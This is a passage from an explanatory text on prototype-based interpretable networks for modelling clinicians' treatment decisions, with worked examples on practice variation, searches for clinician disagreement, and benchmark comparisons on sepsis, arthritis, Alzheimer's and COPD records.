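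Since projected prototypes are readable records, people can edit them. Ming and Qu let users add, change or delete prototypes, then retrain the encoder and weights while holding the users' choices fixed. A rheumatologist who noticed a data error in a prototype could remove that prototype.

### How many prototypes, and how many per prediction

Restricting a network to prototypes cost little accuracy in the original tests:

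| Task | Prototypes | Accuracy | Similar network without prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 15 | 99.22% | 99.24% |
| Heartbeats of five types | 23 | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Proteins from 100 families | 200 | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Positive or negative reviews | 100 | 95.5% | 95.7% |

But 200 proteins are too many to read through to understand a model, and accuracy can stay high even when a model does worse on rare classes. For the heartbeats, precision averaged over the five types fell from 90.0% to 85.0%, so the network's labels for some types were less reliable, but its average recall (the share of each type that it found) rose from 89.3% to 92.6%.

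Ming and Qu also varied the number of prototypes. Accuracy rose steeply at first and levelled off after about 40 for the reviews and 100 for the proteins. They suggest starting with one prototype per class and adding more until the improvement becomes negligible. The right number depends on the data. For sepsis treatment records, Matsson and Johansson found that going from 10 prototypes to 50 or 100 made little difference.

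More prototypes also make individual predictions harder to follow. Matsson and Johansson note that if more than ten prototypes have a similarity close to 1, a reader can no longer reason about the decision. So they separate the total number of prototypes, n, from the number used for each prediction, q. The n prototypes describe practice as a whole, and for each patient the model sets all but the q largest similarities to zero. With n = 10 and q = 2, a clinician can read all ten histories once and compare a new patient with two of them.

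Using so few prototypes can make predictions jump. Suppose prototype C in the worked example had a weight of 2 and was almost exactly as far from the patient as B, at a distance of about 1. If a slightly different blood test made C closer than B, C would replace B, and the probability of giving the drug would rise from 0.81 to 0.93. With all three prototypes, it would be 0.90 in both cases. The model drops the extra similarities only after training, so its weights were not fitted to the shortened list. Before relying on a small q, a developer should check how many patients have second and third prototypes that are almost equally close but have very different weights.

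### Other designs for patient records

Clinical notes are harder to use because one note may describe many conditions. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPatient, a network that predicts a patient's discharge diagnoses from the intensive care admission note. The study used 48,745 notes and 1,266 possible diagnoses, of which patients had 11 on average. For each diagnosis, the network learns which words matter, combines their encodings, and measures the distance from the result to a single prototype for that diagnosis. The same note therefore has one encoding for pneumonia and another for diabetes.

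ProtoPatient converts the distance directly into a score, without a weighted output layer. The score is 0.5 when the distance is zero and lower at any other distance. It can rank patients, but treating it as a probability would be a mistake. Van Aken and colleagues measured the ranking with AUROC, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, averaged over all the diagnoses. ProtoPatient scored 86.9%, or 87.9% when training started from words typical of each diagnosis, while the best earlier model scored 83.5%. The improvement came from combining prototypes with word selection, since prototypes alone reached 81.9% and a standard network with word selection reached 84.7%. The largest gains were for diagnoses with 50 or fewer training cases.

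ProtoPatient has no projection step, so its prototypes remain learned lists of numbers. The program displays the training patient closest to each prototype, so this patient only approximates what the model used. Two doctors who tried it on 20 patients judged that 21 of 23 displayed patients showed typical signs of the diagnosis and that 17 were helpful. Van Aken and colleagues consider having only one prototype per diagnosis a limitation, because most diagnoses present in several ways. One prototype per drug would summarize treatment even less well, because clinicians often prescribe the same drug to very different patients.

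The network in *Predict and Interpret Health Risk Using EHR through Typical Patients* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) groups the encoded patients with k-means and takes the real patient closest to each group's average as a prototype. The encoder changes during training, so the network repeats this selection after 10, 30 and 50 passes through the data. Each time, it pairs the new prototypes with the most similar old ones and holds the lower layers fixed for several passes while the upper layers adjust. Penalties keep the prototypes apart and push them towards different predicted risks. Yu and colleagues avoid the usual clustering and evidence loss terms because these may draw patients towards a group they do not belong to.

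They also argue that similarity alone discards too much information about the patient, so their network uses the similarities only to reweight the patient's own encoding. When they predicted from similarity alone, AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.765 for 662 patients with kidney failure and from 0.871 to 0.849 for 21,139 intensive care patients. It hardly changed for a third dataset, on sepsis. But using the patient's encoding makes the explanation less complete, because two patients with the same similarities may get different predictions, and the typical patients cannot explain the difference. ProSeNet and the treatment model always give two such patients the same prediction.

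The kidney patients also show that a single prototype's outcome can be misleading. Yu and colleagues list six typical patients and, separately, statistics for the six groups they represent. The two lists appear to number the groups differently, but age and sex make it fairly clear which patient belongs to which group. A 42-year-old woman who died seems to represent a group that was 88% women, with an average age of 39, in which 9.5% died. A 79-year-old man who survived seems to represent a mostly male group with an average age of 75, in which 76% died. The method chooses prototypes without regard to outcome, so a displayed patient's outcome can be the opposite of what is usual in the group.

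More recent designs try to make the match easier to inspect. The network in Karolczak and Stefanowski's *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) sorts each test result into ranges whose boundaries it learns. It then compares small combinations of ranges, such as raised glucose with a high body mass index, and finally replaces each prototype with part of a real patient's record. A clinician can see which results were involved in a match. Sorting results into ranges loses some precision, however. If the learned centres of two neighbouring ranges are 30 and 40, the boundary is 35, so results of 34 and 36 fall in different ranges while 36 and 40 fall in the same one.

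*ProtoEHR* (Cai, 2025) uses prototypes at the level of medical codes, visits and whole patients. *ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares heart tracings with segments of real tracings. Both keep the basic idea but allow a match on something smaller than an entire patient.

The health check-up model of Rana and colleagues has no encoder. Each prototype is a set of values for the original measurements, with the label "healthy" or "diseased", so anyone can compare a person with it measurement by measurement. To score a person, the program adds prototypes, nearest first, until it has at least one of each label, and gives each a weight of 1 divided by its distance. The risk is the diseased prototypes' share of the total weight. With diseased prototypes at distances of 1 and 1.5 and a healthy one at 2, the risk is 1.67 / 2.17, or 0.77.

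### Why the record may not explain the match

Most of these networks compare encodings rather than the records that a clinician would compare. One of Ming and Qu's prototypes is a review that praises a restaurant's pizza but complains about slow delivery. One of its closest neighbours, with a similarity of 0.76, praises the service but complains about bland food. A person looking for similar complaints would not have paired them. The network probably did so because both reviews turn from praise to criticism, which helps to predict the rating.

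Training likewise pushes a treatment model to group patients by whatever predicts the prescription. In rheumatoid arthritis, patients often stay on the same drug from one visit to the next, so the encoder may place two patients close together mainly because they take the same drug, even if their joints are in very different condition. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* credits the adaptable space for the network's high accuracy, but that adaptability also makes it hard to explain why a patient matches a prototype.

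The display may also leave out measurements that affected the match. In their sepsis study, Matsson and Johansson chart each prototype patient's heart rate, blood pressure, a score for organ failure, and treatment. The encoder used 17 measurements and the previous doses, so two patients could match because of their kidney function without the charts showing it. Displaying all 17 would help, but the clinician would still not know how the encoder had combined them. Karolczak and Stefanowski's design reduces this problem by naming the results in each match, although a small network still determines how close two combinations are. According to *ProtoSSL* (2026), researchers must measure for each model whether people agree with how it scores similarity.

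Developers can partly check why a record matched a prototype by editing the record and recalculating the similarity. If deleting the cancer from the 69-year-old's history lowered the similarity from 0.91 to 0.40, the cancer contributed a great deal to the match. If the similarity fell only to 0.90, the cancer probably contributed little, even if the prototype patient had cancer too. But testing one entry at a time can miss entries that duplicate each other. If the history also listed a cancer drug, deleting either entry might change little, while deleting both would lower the similarity sharply.

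## What a few patients can show about variation in treatment

A rheumatologist who agrees that a prototype resembles the patient in the clinic may want to know how other clinicians have treated such people. The rheumatologist could look at the treatment the prototype patient received, the model's treatment probabilities for the prototype patient, or the mix of treatments among everyone the prototype represents. These can differ greatly.

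A prototype might stand for 100 people with rheumatoid arthritis whose first biologic has failed. Fifty have healthy hearts, and clinicians give 90% of them a JAK inhibitor. The other 50 have had a heart attack, and clinicians give the drug to only 30% of them. The prototype patient has a healthy heart but is one of the few in that subgroup who received another biologic. An accurate model would give this patient a 0.9 probability of receiving a JAK inhibitor, and 60% of the whole group receive one.

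The treatment a prototype patient received is the weakest of these guides, because projection chooses a history without regard to the treatment that followed. If the more common treatment has a probability of 0.6 at each of ten prototypes, about four of the ten patients will have received something else, and the chance that all ten received the more common treatment is 0.6%. Matsson and Johansson plot the model's probabilities at each prototype, which is more informative. For one of their sepsis prototypes, every dose of intravenous fluid is about equally probable, so the dose that patient received is almost no evidence about practice.

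The probabilities at a prototype apply to patients with that history. Describing the whole group also requires a rule for who belongs to it. Matsson divides each patient among the prototypes in proportion to similarity, so the patient in the earlier worked example, with similarities of 0.91, 0.37 and 0.02, would count 70% towards prototype A and 28% towards B. Adding up these shares over all patients gives each group's size, and the shares can also be used to weight the treatments patients received. As with medoids, outliers can inflate these groups. A patient at distances of 3.0, 3.2 and 4.0 from the prototypes resembles none of them, but more than three quarters of that patient still counts towards the nearest. A clinic that reports group sizes should count such patients separately.

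### One probability, three worlds

Even an accurate share for the whole group leaves out something important. Suppose ten clinicians each see 100 patients who look alike in the records, and 600 of the 1,000 patients get a certain drug. At least three worlds fit these numbers:

- In the *chance world*, every clinician treats 60 of their 100 patients, and nothing about the patients determines which 60.
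- In the *divided world*, six clinicians give the drug to all their patients and four never give it.
- In the *hidden-factor world*, all ten clinicians follow the same rule, which is to give the drug unless the patient looks frail. Nobody records frailty, and 40 of each clinician's patients are frail.

A model given only the recorded history correctly assigns the drug a probability of 0.6 in all three worlds. A better encoder, more prototypes or more records of the same kind would not distinguish the worlds, because the same histories lead to the same mix of treatments in each one.

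The *law of total variance* describes what is missing. If the treatment A is 1 for patients who got the drug and 0 for the rest, its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in each world. When the records also name the clinician, C, an analyst can split this total in two:

Var(A) = Var(E[A | C]) + E[Var(A | C)]

total variance = (variance of the clinicians' treatment rates) + (average variance among each clinician's own patients)

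In the divided world the treatment rate is 1 for six clinicians and 0 for four, so the variance of the rates is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, which equals the total variance. In the other two worlds every clinician has a rate of 0.6, so the rates do not vary.

| World | Total variance | Between clinicians | Within clinicians | Explained by frailty, if recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
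| Divided | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden factor | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Recording the clinician's identity therefore reveals the divided world, but the chance and hidden-factor worlds still look the same. Recording frailty would tell them apart. A trial that assigns some patients to the drug, some to no drug and some to their doctor's usual judgement might also do so, as *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) explains. Suppose half of patients recover if everyone gets the drug and 40% recover if nobody does. If doctors treat 60% of the third group for reasons unrelated to who benefits, 46% of that group should recover (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40%). A rate of 55% would mean that the doctors are using some useful information, whether they know it or not. A rate of 46% would not rule this out, since good and bad decisions can cancel out.

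Advice to give everyone the drug would change the habits of four clinicians in the divided world, but in the hidden-factor world it would put 400 frail people on a drug that their clinicians had deliberately avoided. Off-policy evaluation also depends on which world produced the records. In the chance world, comparing treated and untreated patients is as fair as a randomised trial. In the divided world, the comparison is between the patients of six clinicians and those of the other four, and the two groups of clinicians may differ in the other care they give. In the hidden-factor world, no frail patient got the drug and every robust patient did, so there is no overlap, although the model's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 imply that there is.

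### Reading the split in real clinics

Real clinics mix these worlds, which makes the variance split harder to interpret. If half the clinicians treat 80% of their patients and the other half treat 40%, a patient is twice as likely to get the drug from a clinician in the first group. But the variance between clinicians is only 0.04 of a total of 0.24, or 17%. Yes-or-no decisions leave a lot of variance within each clinician's patients unless the probability of treatment is close to 0 or 1. *Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities* (2025) found that 92% to 94% of the variance in whether patients received brachytherapy, a form of internal radiotherapy, remained within groups, and pointed out that this can happen even when the model's probabilities are correct. The clinicians' treatment rates are easier to interpret than the variance share.

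Rates based on few patients also differ by chance. If ten clinicians all have a true rate of 60% and see 100 such patients each, their observed rates will mostly fall between 50% and 70%. With nine patients each, the standard deviation of the observed rates rises from 5 to 16 percentage points, so the clinicians could easily appear to treat these patients differently even when they don't.

The individual clinician's influence also varies with the task. Prescribers accounted for 74% of the variance in waiting times for a biologic in the Ontario study. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), where physicians graded AI answers to health questions, the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and 81.8% was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the uncertainty came from missing information that somebody could have supplied.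 Questions that were ambiguous for other reasons produced no more disagreement than usual. Grading an answer differs from treating a patient, but these results suggest that disagreement may reflect missing information more than fixed habits.

Even when records don't identify clinicians, they limit how much prescribing rates can differ between clinicians. The variance between clinicians cannot exceed the total variance, which is p(1 − p) for a drug prescribed with probability p. At a prototype where that probability is 0.95, the total variance is less than 0.05, and if clinicians see similar numbers of such patients, at most one in twenty clinicians can be never prescribing the drug. A probability near 0.5 is compatible with anything from all clinicians prescribing the drug at the same rate to some always prescribing it and the rest never doing so. Prototypes can therefore give good evidence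 that clinicians agree, but they can only show where clinicians might disagree.

A clinic can also ask ten of its clinicians to read the same prototype and say what they would prescribe. Because they all have the same information, an unrecorded fact about the patient cannot explain differences in their answers. If the clinicians have settled but different preferences, six would choose the drug and give the same answer a month later. If their choices vary by chance, some would change their minds. If a hidden factor explains the variation in practice, they would probably ask how frail the patient is. Answers on paper may differ from what clinicians do in practice, but they are easy to collect for ten prototypes. Language models are a poor substitute for the clinicians. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared physicians' decisions on a set of cases with those of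 models that answered each case ten times. The models usually gave the same answer every time, even on cases where the physicians disagreed.

### When leftover variation is practice variation

Matsson treats the remaining variation in treatment between similar patients as practice variation, assuming that the recorded state captures every relevant confounder. In the three worlds, this assumption rules out hidden frailty, so the remaining 0.24 would come from chance or from differences between clinicians. Both count as practice variation because the patients' condition explains neither.

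An assumption about confounders alone is slightly too weak for identifying practice variation. Confounders affect both the treatment and the outcome, and they are the only variables off-policy evaluation has to account for. Suppose some patients prefer tablets to injections, and this preference has no effect on how well they do. Ignoring it would not bias an evaluation, but it would make warranted differences in treatment look like practice variation. The remaining variation can be read as practice variation only if the records contain everything relevant to the treatment decision, including what the patient wanted.

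No statistical test of the same records can confirm that they include every patient characteristic that influenced treatment. Matsson acknowledges that unmeasured confounders may exist in both the rheumatoid arthritis and the sepsis data. It is therefore safer to treat the variation that recorded characteristics don't explain as an upper limit on practice variation. Similarly, Matsson notes that the variety found by counting patients' treatment sequences shrinks once their characteristics are taken into account.

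The limit usually falls as the records improve. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) estimated treatment probabilities in three subgroups of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, and found that decisions tended to look less uncertain as patient descriptions became more complete. It also explains why a missing variable can matter a great deal for one kind of patient and hardly at all for another. For example, a family history of thyroid cancer is critical when a young man has a single thyroid nodule and normal thyroid function. The assumption could therefore be reasonable for nine prototypes and badly wrong for the tenth, so an expert should consider each one separately and ask what missing information a clinician would want about that patient.

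### Prototypes that merge different patients

A model can also create a hidden factor by ignoring information in the records. In the example with JAK inhibitors, the records included heart attacks, but one prototype represented patients with and without them. The group's share of 0.6 gives a variance of 0.24, of which 0.09 comes from the difference between the two kinds of patient and 0.15 comes from variation within each kind. Treating all 0.24 as practice variation would overstate it by 60%.

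Merging these patients into one group also distorts treatment advice. If a clinic recommended the most common treatment in each group, everyone in this one would get a JAK inhibitor, including the half with a previous heart attack, 70% of whom had received something else. The figure of 0.6 would make the recommendation look moderately well supported for the whole group.

Matsson notes that a model with too few prototypes may be too restricted to describe the behaviour policy accurately. Two patients get the same probabilities if their distances to each prototype match, and with fewer prototypes this can happen more often to very different patients. Training can move such patients apart, but doing so for a small group does little to reduce the prediction error.

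Adding prototypes reduces merging but leaves fewer patients in each group. If 12 of 20 patients got a drug, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, while for 1,200 of 2,000 the range is 58% to 62%. Unlike hidden frailty, merging can be detected in the records. A developer can split each prototype's group by recorded variables such as heart disease, age and kidney function, and compare the treatment rate in each subgroup with the model's probabilities. In the example, if the rate among people with a previous heart attack were 30% and the model gave 0.6, the group would need a second prototype.

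### What to show beside each prototype

The simplest remedy is to put numbers beside each prototype: how many patients it stands for, how many received each treatment, the model's probabilities at the prototype, and how treatment rates differ among clinicians. In the divided world, a note could read, "1,000 similar patients, 600 treated; six clinicians treated all of theirs and four treated none." It would then hardly matter whether the prototype patient got the drug. In a small hospital, such a note could identify individual clinicians, so the hospital may prefer to report a range.

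Criticisms help less here because they are patients with unusual histories. Clinicians may agree completely about how to treat an unusual patient, and the ten clinicians in the divided world disagree about patients who are all typical. Finding such disagreement requires a search that uses both the treatment and the identity of the clinician who chose it.

### Searching for disagreement directly

Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*, search the records for the types of patient whose treatment depends most on who treats them. A type of patient is a region, S, of the possible histories, and the score for a region is:

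Q(S, G) = E_S[Cov(Y, G | X)] = E_S[(Y − E[Y | X]) × G]

Here X is the recorded history, and Y is 1 if the clinician chose the drug and 0 if not. G is 1 for clinicians in a chosen group and 0 for the others, and E_S is the average over patients in the region. E[Y | X] is the probability, under the behaviour policy, that a patient with history X gets the drug. The score is the average of Y − E[Y | X] over all patients in the region, counting zero for patients whose clinician is outside the group. The highest-scoring group consists of the clinicians who use the drug more often than the model predicts.

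In the divided world, these are the six clinicians who always treat. Each of their 600 patients contributes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and averaging over all 1,000 patients gives Q = 0.24. In the chance and hidden-factor worlds, each clinician's 60 differences of 0.4 and 40 differences of −0.6 sum to zero, so Q is 0. In the clinic where half the clinicians treat 80% and half treat 40%, Q is 0.10. Doubling Q gives the average gap between a clinician's rate and the rate the model predicts. In this last clinic, that gap is 20 percentage points.

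Lim and colleagues designed the method for records with few patients per clinician. It needs only one model of the behaviour policy for all clinicians. Not every clinician has to see every type of patient, as long as more than one sees each type.

It also makes a weaker assumption than the one needed to interpret leftover variation as practice variation. Unrecorded factors cause a problem only if they influence both the decision and which clinician the patient sees. Unrecorded frailty, for example, causes no problem if every clinician has the same share of frail patients. But if four of the ten clinicians run a clinic for frail people and the other six see everyone else, Q is also 0.24 in the hidden-factor world, and good care looks like an arbitrary division between clinicians.

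The search alternates between choosing a group of clinicians and choosing a region of patients. It starts with all patients and groups the clinicians whose decisions exceed the model's predictions on average. A second model then estimates, from patients' histories, which patients have large positive differences in that group, and the search keeps the highest-scoring fraction, say a quarter, as the region. It regroups the clinicians using only those patients and repeats both steps until the region stops changing. If the second model is a small decision tree, a few readable rules describe the region.

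The search always finds some region, even if all clinicians follow the same policy. To choose the region's size, Lim and colleagues shuffle the clinicians' names among the patients, rerun the search many times, and pick the size at which the score from the real data stands out most from the scores from the shuffled data.

The method was first tested on 4,550 real criminal cases with simulated decisions, so that the right answer was known. In one test, half of the simulated decision-makers predicted reoffending in 87% of drug possession cases, and the other half did so in 60%. The method identified the cases where the two groups differed well and outperformed the alternatives, some of which deteriorated quickly as the number of decision-makers rose to 87 and each one had fewer cases. It often assigned decision-makers to the wrong group but still found the right kind of case. It is therefore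 better suited to describing where practice differs than to ranking individual doctors.

The medical test used insurance records of the first drug that people received for type 2 diabetes. The standard choice is metformin. After dropping practices with fewer than four patients, the researchers had 3,576 patients at 176 group practices. The search for the most divided quarter of patients found two types:

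- people with a kidney filtration rate (eGFR) below 71.5, where lower values mean weaker kidneys
- people with a filtration rate above 98.5 and a creatinine level above 0.815 milligrams per decilitre

Disagreement about giving metformin to patients with weak kidneys makes sense, because doctors have traditionally linked the drug to a dangerous build-up of acid in such patients, and guidelines were lacking for the worst cases. The other type of patient has no obvious reason to avoid metformin, but on average only 78% received it. Lim and colleagues suggest that practice could be standardised for these patients.

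On patients held back from the search, the region scored 0.092, while 100 random regions of the same size averaged 0.051, with a standard deviation of 0.007. In other words, practices differed from the model's expectation by about 18 percentage points in the region and 10 elsewhere. Much of both gaps may be due to chance, since most practices had few patients in the test. Chance differences are also larger where decisions are harder to predict, so a region could score higher than random ones even if its practices did not systematically differ. Shuffling the practice names among the region's patients would be a stricter comparison. The published results also seem to come from a split of the data that the researchers chose partly for its statistical significance, which would make the region look somewhat clearer than it is. Lim and colleagues recommend treating such regions as hypotheses to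 test on independent data, and leave it to clinical experts to judge whether the variation is a problem.

The search and the prototypes could work well together. The search produces rules such as "filtration rate above 98.5", which are precise but do not describe a particular patient. A clinic could choose a medoid from each region and show that patient's record alongside the number of practices that mostly used metformin and the number that mostly did not.

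## Record studies: how closely prototype models match the treatment given

The probabilities beside a prototype describe practice only if the model predicts real treatment decisions well. Researchers test this on old records by fitting the model to some patients, predicting the treatment of others, and comparing the predictions with what clinicians did. The score measures only agreement with clinicians, so a model that reproduces a common mistake scores as well as one that reproduces good care.

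### Ten prototypes and 25 treatments for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In intensive care, clinicians treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Matsson and Johansson used records from MIMIC-III, a public intensive care database, and divided each stay into four-hour steps. They sorted the doses of each treatment into five levels, giving 25 possible combinations. Their prototype networks had ten prototypes and used the two most similar ones for each prediction.

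| Model | Input | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | latest step | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.0112 |
| Random forest | latest step | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.0037 |
| Ordinary feedforward network | latest step | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.0041 |
| Prototype network | latest step | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.0069 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | whole history | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.0056 |
| Prototype network | whole history | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.0057 |

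Accuracy is the share of decisions for which the model's most probable treatment was the one the patient received. With the whole patient history as input, accuracy was 57% for the prototype network and 62% for the recurrent network. The confidence intervals are about one percentage point wide, so chance does not explain the gap. Accuracy counts a predicted dose one level above the one given as a miss, the same as a dose four levels above it.

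AUROC is a less strict measure. An AUROC of 0.91 means that, given one decision in which clinicians used a treatment and another in which they did not, the model assigns the treatment a higher probability in the first about 91% of the time. With 25 treatments, the score averages many such comparisons.

Calibration error compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. If the model gives a group of patients a 0.30 probability of some treatment and 25% of them receive it, the gap is 0.05. The figures in the table are small because they average over 25 treatments, most of them improbable for any one patient. The average probability of a treatment is 0.04, so a gap of 0.0057 is about a seventh of the average. For logistic regression, the gap is more than a quarter of the average. The prototype network was as well calibrated as the recurrent network, and the random forest was better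 calibrated than both.

Restricting the network to prototypes led to about five fewer correct decisions in 100. Adding the earlier history led to only one more, and the random forest matched the recurrent network without using that history. Most of the useful information was in the latest measurements and the previous doses. Matsson and Johansson found that larger prototype models could approach the accuracy of opaque models.

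### Four diseases and eight representations of history

Matsson and colleagues later ran a broader comparison on four kinds of decision:

| Condition | Patients | Decision | Options | Median decisions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1,605 | whether to order an MRI scan | 2 | 3 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 4,391 | which class of drug to give | 8 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 20,932 | doses of fluid and vasopressor | 25 | 13 |
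| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 7,977 | doses of fluid and sedative | 25 | 18 |

The arthritis patients came from an American registry that had enrolled 42,068 people. The study included only those who started their first biologic or targeted drug while in the registry.

Simple models such as logistic regression need a fixed number of inputs, so the study tested seven fixed-length summaries of each history. The simplest used only the current observations or only the previous treatment. The most detailed combined both with totals over the whole history and details of the last one or two visits. For the fictitious 69-year-old with arthritis, the totals would include two visits with cancer noted, three with methotrexate and two with a TNF inhibitor. These totals show that cancer was recorded, but not the order of events. The eighth representation was the full history, used for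 models that can process sequences.

Two of those models are direct alternatives to prototypes. The recurrent tree, from Pace, Chan and van der Schaar's *POETREE* (2022), is a decision tree that adapts to the patient's history. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to produce a small logistic regression for each decision. The researchers tuned each model by trying five random settings and repeated the whole procedure on five different splits of the patients. The prototype network could have up to 10 prototypes for Alzheimer's disease and arthritis, and up to 30 for the two intensive care tasks.

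The table gives average AUROC as a percentage. "Summary" means the current observations, the previous treatment and the totals.

| Model | Alzheimer's | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, current observations only | 56.2 | 61.7 | 82.1 | 77.9 |
| Decision tree, previous treatment only | 53.8 | 94.7 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Logistic regression, summary | 65.3 | 96.1 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
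| Decision tree, summary | 65.0 | 96.5 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| Recurrent tree | 62.8 | 90.0 | 77.0 | 81.9 |
| Contextualized policy recovery | 68.7 | – | – | – |
| Prototype network | 66.7 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 68.0 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 96.5 |

The prototype network came within 1.3 points of the recurrent network on every task. Matsson and colleagues conclude in their abstract that interpretable sequence models perform on par with opaque ones. That fairly describes the prototype network, but the recurrent tree trailed by almost 19 points on sepsis. Some of that shortfall may reflect limited tuning, since each model was tried with only five random settings.

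A plain decision tree with a good summary did slightly better than the prototype network on arthritis and COPD. It was also better calibrated on all four tasks. On arthritis, its calibration error was 0.5 percentage points, against 1.1 for the prototype network. Better calibration is an advantage for off-policy evaluation, which divides by the predicted probabilities. The prototype network most clearly outperformed simple models on sepsis, where it beat the tree by 2.6 points.

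The type of summary also matters. For Alzheimer's disease, logistic regression scored 65.3 when the summary added up past observations and 56.5 when it averaged them. Unlike an average, a total grows with each visit, so it also shows roughly how far along the patient is, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Why a high score can mislead

The most important result in the comparison is the arthritis score from the previous treatment alone. A tree given only the drug the patient was already taking scored 94.7, while the prototype network, given the full history, scored 96.2. Since 50 is chance, the previous treatment accounts for 44.7 of the network's 46.2 points above chance, or 97%. The share is also 97% for COPD and about 90% for sepsis, but only 23% for Alzheimer's disease.

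For example, suppose 100 patients take one of two drugs, 50 on each, and 90% of each group stay on their drug at the next visit. A model that gives every patient a 0.9 probability of staying predicts the next drug with 90% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.90 and perfect calibration. Yet it is wrong about all ten patients who switched, and it gives them the same probability of staying as the 90 who stayed.

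The last few points of AUROC still matter. An AUROC of 94.7 means that the model ranks 5.3% of comparisons wrongly, and the prototype network reduced this to 3.8%, more than a quarter fewer errors. But a headline figure of 96% would suggest to a clinician that the model explains how rheumatologists choose drugs, when the score mostly reflects that rheumatologists tend not to change them.

Deuschel and colleagues found the same pattern in a different setting. They predicted antibiotic prescriptions for 4,195 intensive care patients using many small regressions, which they then grouped. After the first time step, the regressions split into two clusters. In one, 99.8% belonged to patients who had received antibiotics at the previous step, and in the other, 99.3% belonged to patients who had not. Continuing treatment is often good practice, both for antibiotics, since protocols rarely recommend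 courses shorter than five days, and for an arthritis drug that works. A high score from predicting continued treatment therefore reflects real practice, but it is little help in understanding how clinicians choose when they have to make a new decision.

Low scores can mislead too. In the chance world described earlier, a model that gives every patient a probability of 0.6 describes practice exactly, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it cannot rank identical patients. The scores between 60 and 70 for Alzheimer's disease could therefore mean that the models are poor, that the records lack something, or that doctors differ in when they order scans. Matsson and colleagues lean towards the last explanation. A published diagnostic policy uses only variables that the records contain, which suggests that no important variable is missing. Comparing a prototype model with a flexible network on the same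 records is more informative than the raw score, because both models face the same limit.

### Patients whose treatment changes

Average scores give the most weight to the most common situation, which is often a stable patient on unchanged treatment. Matsson and colleagues therefore divided the sepsis patients into six groups by how quickly their NEWS2 warning score was changing. Hospitals calculate this score from vital signs, and a higher score means a sicker patient.

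| Input to logistic regression | Improving fast | Fairly stable | Worsening fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous treatment only | −10.5% | −7.1% and −6.7% | −9.2% |
| Current observations and previous treatment | −3.6% | −3.9% and −4.0% | −3.2% |
| The same plus totals | −2.9% | −3.3% and −3.3% | −2.6% |

The table shows how far the AUROC of logistic regression fell below that of the prototype network, with two figures for the two most stable groups. Logistic regression using only the previous treatment worked least well for patients whose condition was changing fast, the patients whose doses clinicians are most likely to adjust. With a fuller summary, logistic regression came within about 3% of the prototype network in every group. The prototype network therefore had only a modest advantage, and a few well-chosen totals provided most of what it learned from the full sequence.

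Early in a sepsis stay, the previous treatment predicted the next dose poorly, and current observations were important. Later, the previous treatment predicted it well, possibly because patients stabilise and clinicians repeat what they did four hours before. A model that looks accurate over a whole stay may therefore be weakest in the first hours, when clinicians make the decisions that writers of a new guideline would most want to influence.

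For arthritis, the researchers examined the visits at which patients switched drugs. A decision tree needed around 30 leaves, or final groups, to predict the new drug nearly as well as any tree could. They also compared the recurrent network with a logistic regression that used only the current visit and the previous treatment. The two usually predicted the same new drug, but the regression confused a rarer choice, a non-TNF biologic combined with a conventional drug, with more common treatments. Neither test included the prototype network, so they give no direct evidence on how well prototypes predict a change of arthritis drug, which a rheumatologist would most want to look up.

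Small differences in fit also accumulate over time. Off-policy evaluation multiplies the inverse probabilities of all the treatments a patient received. If a model gives each treatment a probability of 0.9, the product after ten visits is 2.9. If the probability is 0.8, the product is 9.3. In the arthritis data, the median product grew much faster for logistic regression with a coarse history than for the recurrent network, although their AUROCs differed by only one or two points. Large products give a few patients most of the weight and make the estimate unstable.

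### Separating continued treatment from new choices

One solution is to model the two decisions separately. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* fits one decision tree to predict whether a patient will switch and another, trained only on switches, to predict the new drug. The combined probability is:

p(previous drug) = 1 − p(switch)

p(another drug) = p(switch) × p(that drug, given a switch)

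Suppose the chance of switching is 0.1, and the second tree gives 0.3 to the patient's current drug, 0.4 to a JAK inhibitor and 0.3 to another biologic. A patient cannot switch to the current drug, so the method removes its 0.3 and rescales the others to 0.57 and 0.43. The final probabilities are 0.9 for staying, 0.057 for the JAK inhibitor and 0.043 for the other biologic.

Many splits in an ordinary tree are redundant. In the arthritis data, one side of the tree split mainly on the previous treatment, and the resulting branches for each drug repeated many of the same rules. With separate trees for whether patients switch and what happens when they do, a reader can see at once that a large group of patients had less than a 7% chance of switching.

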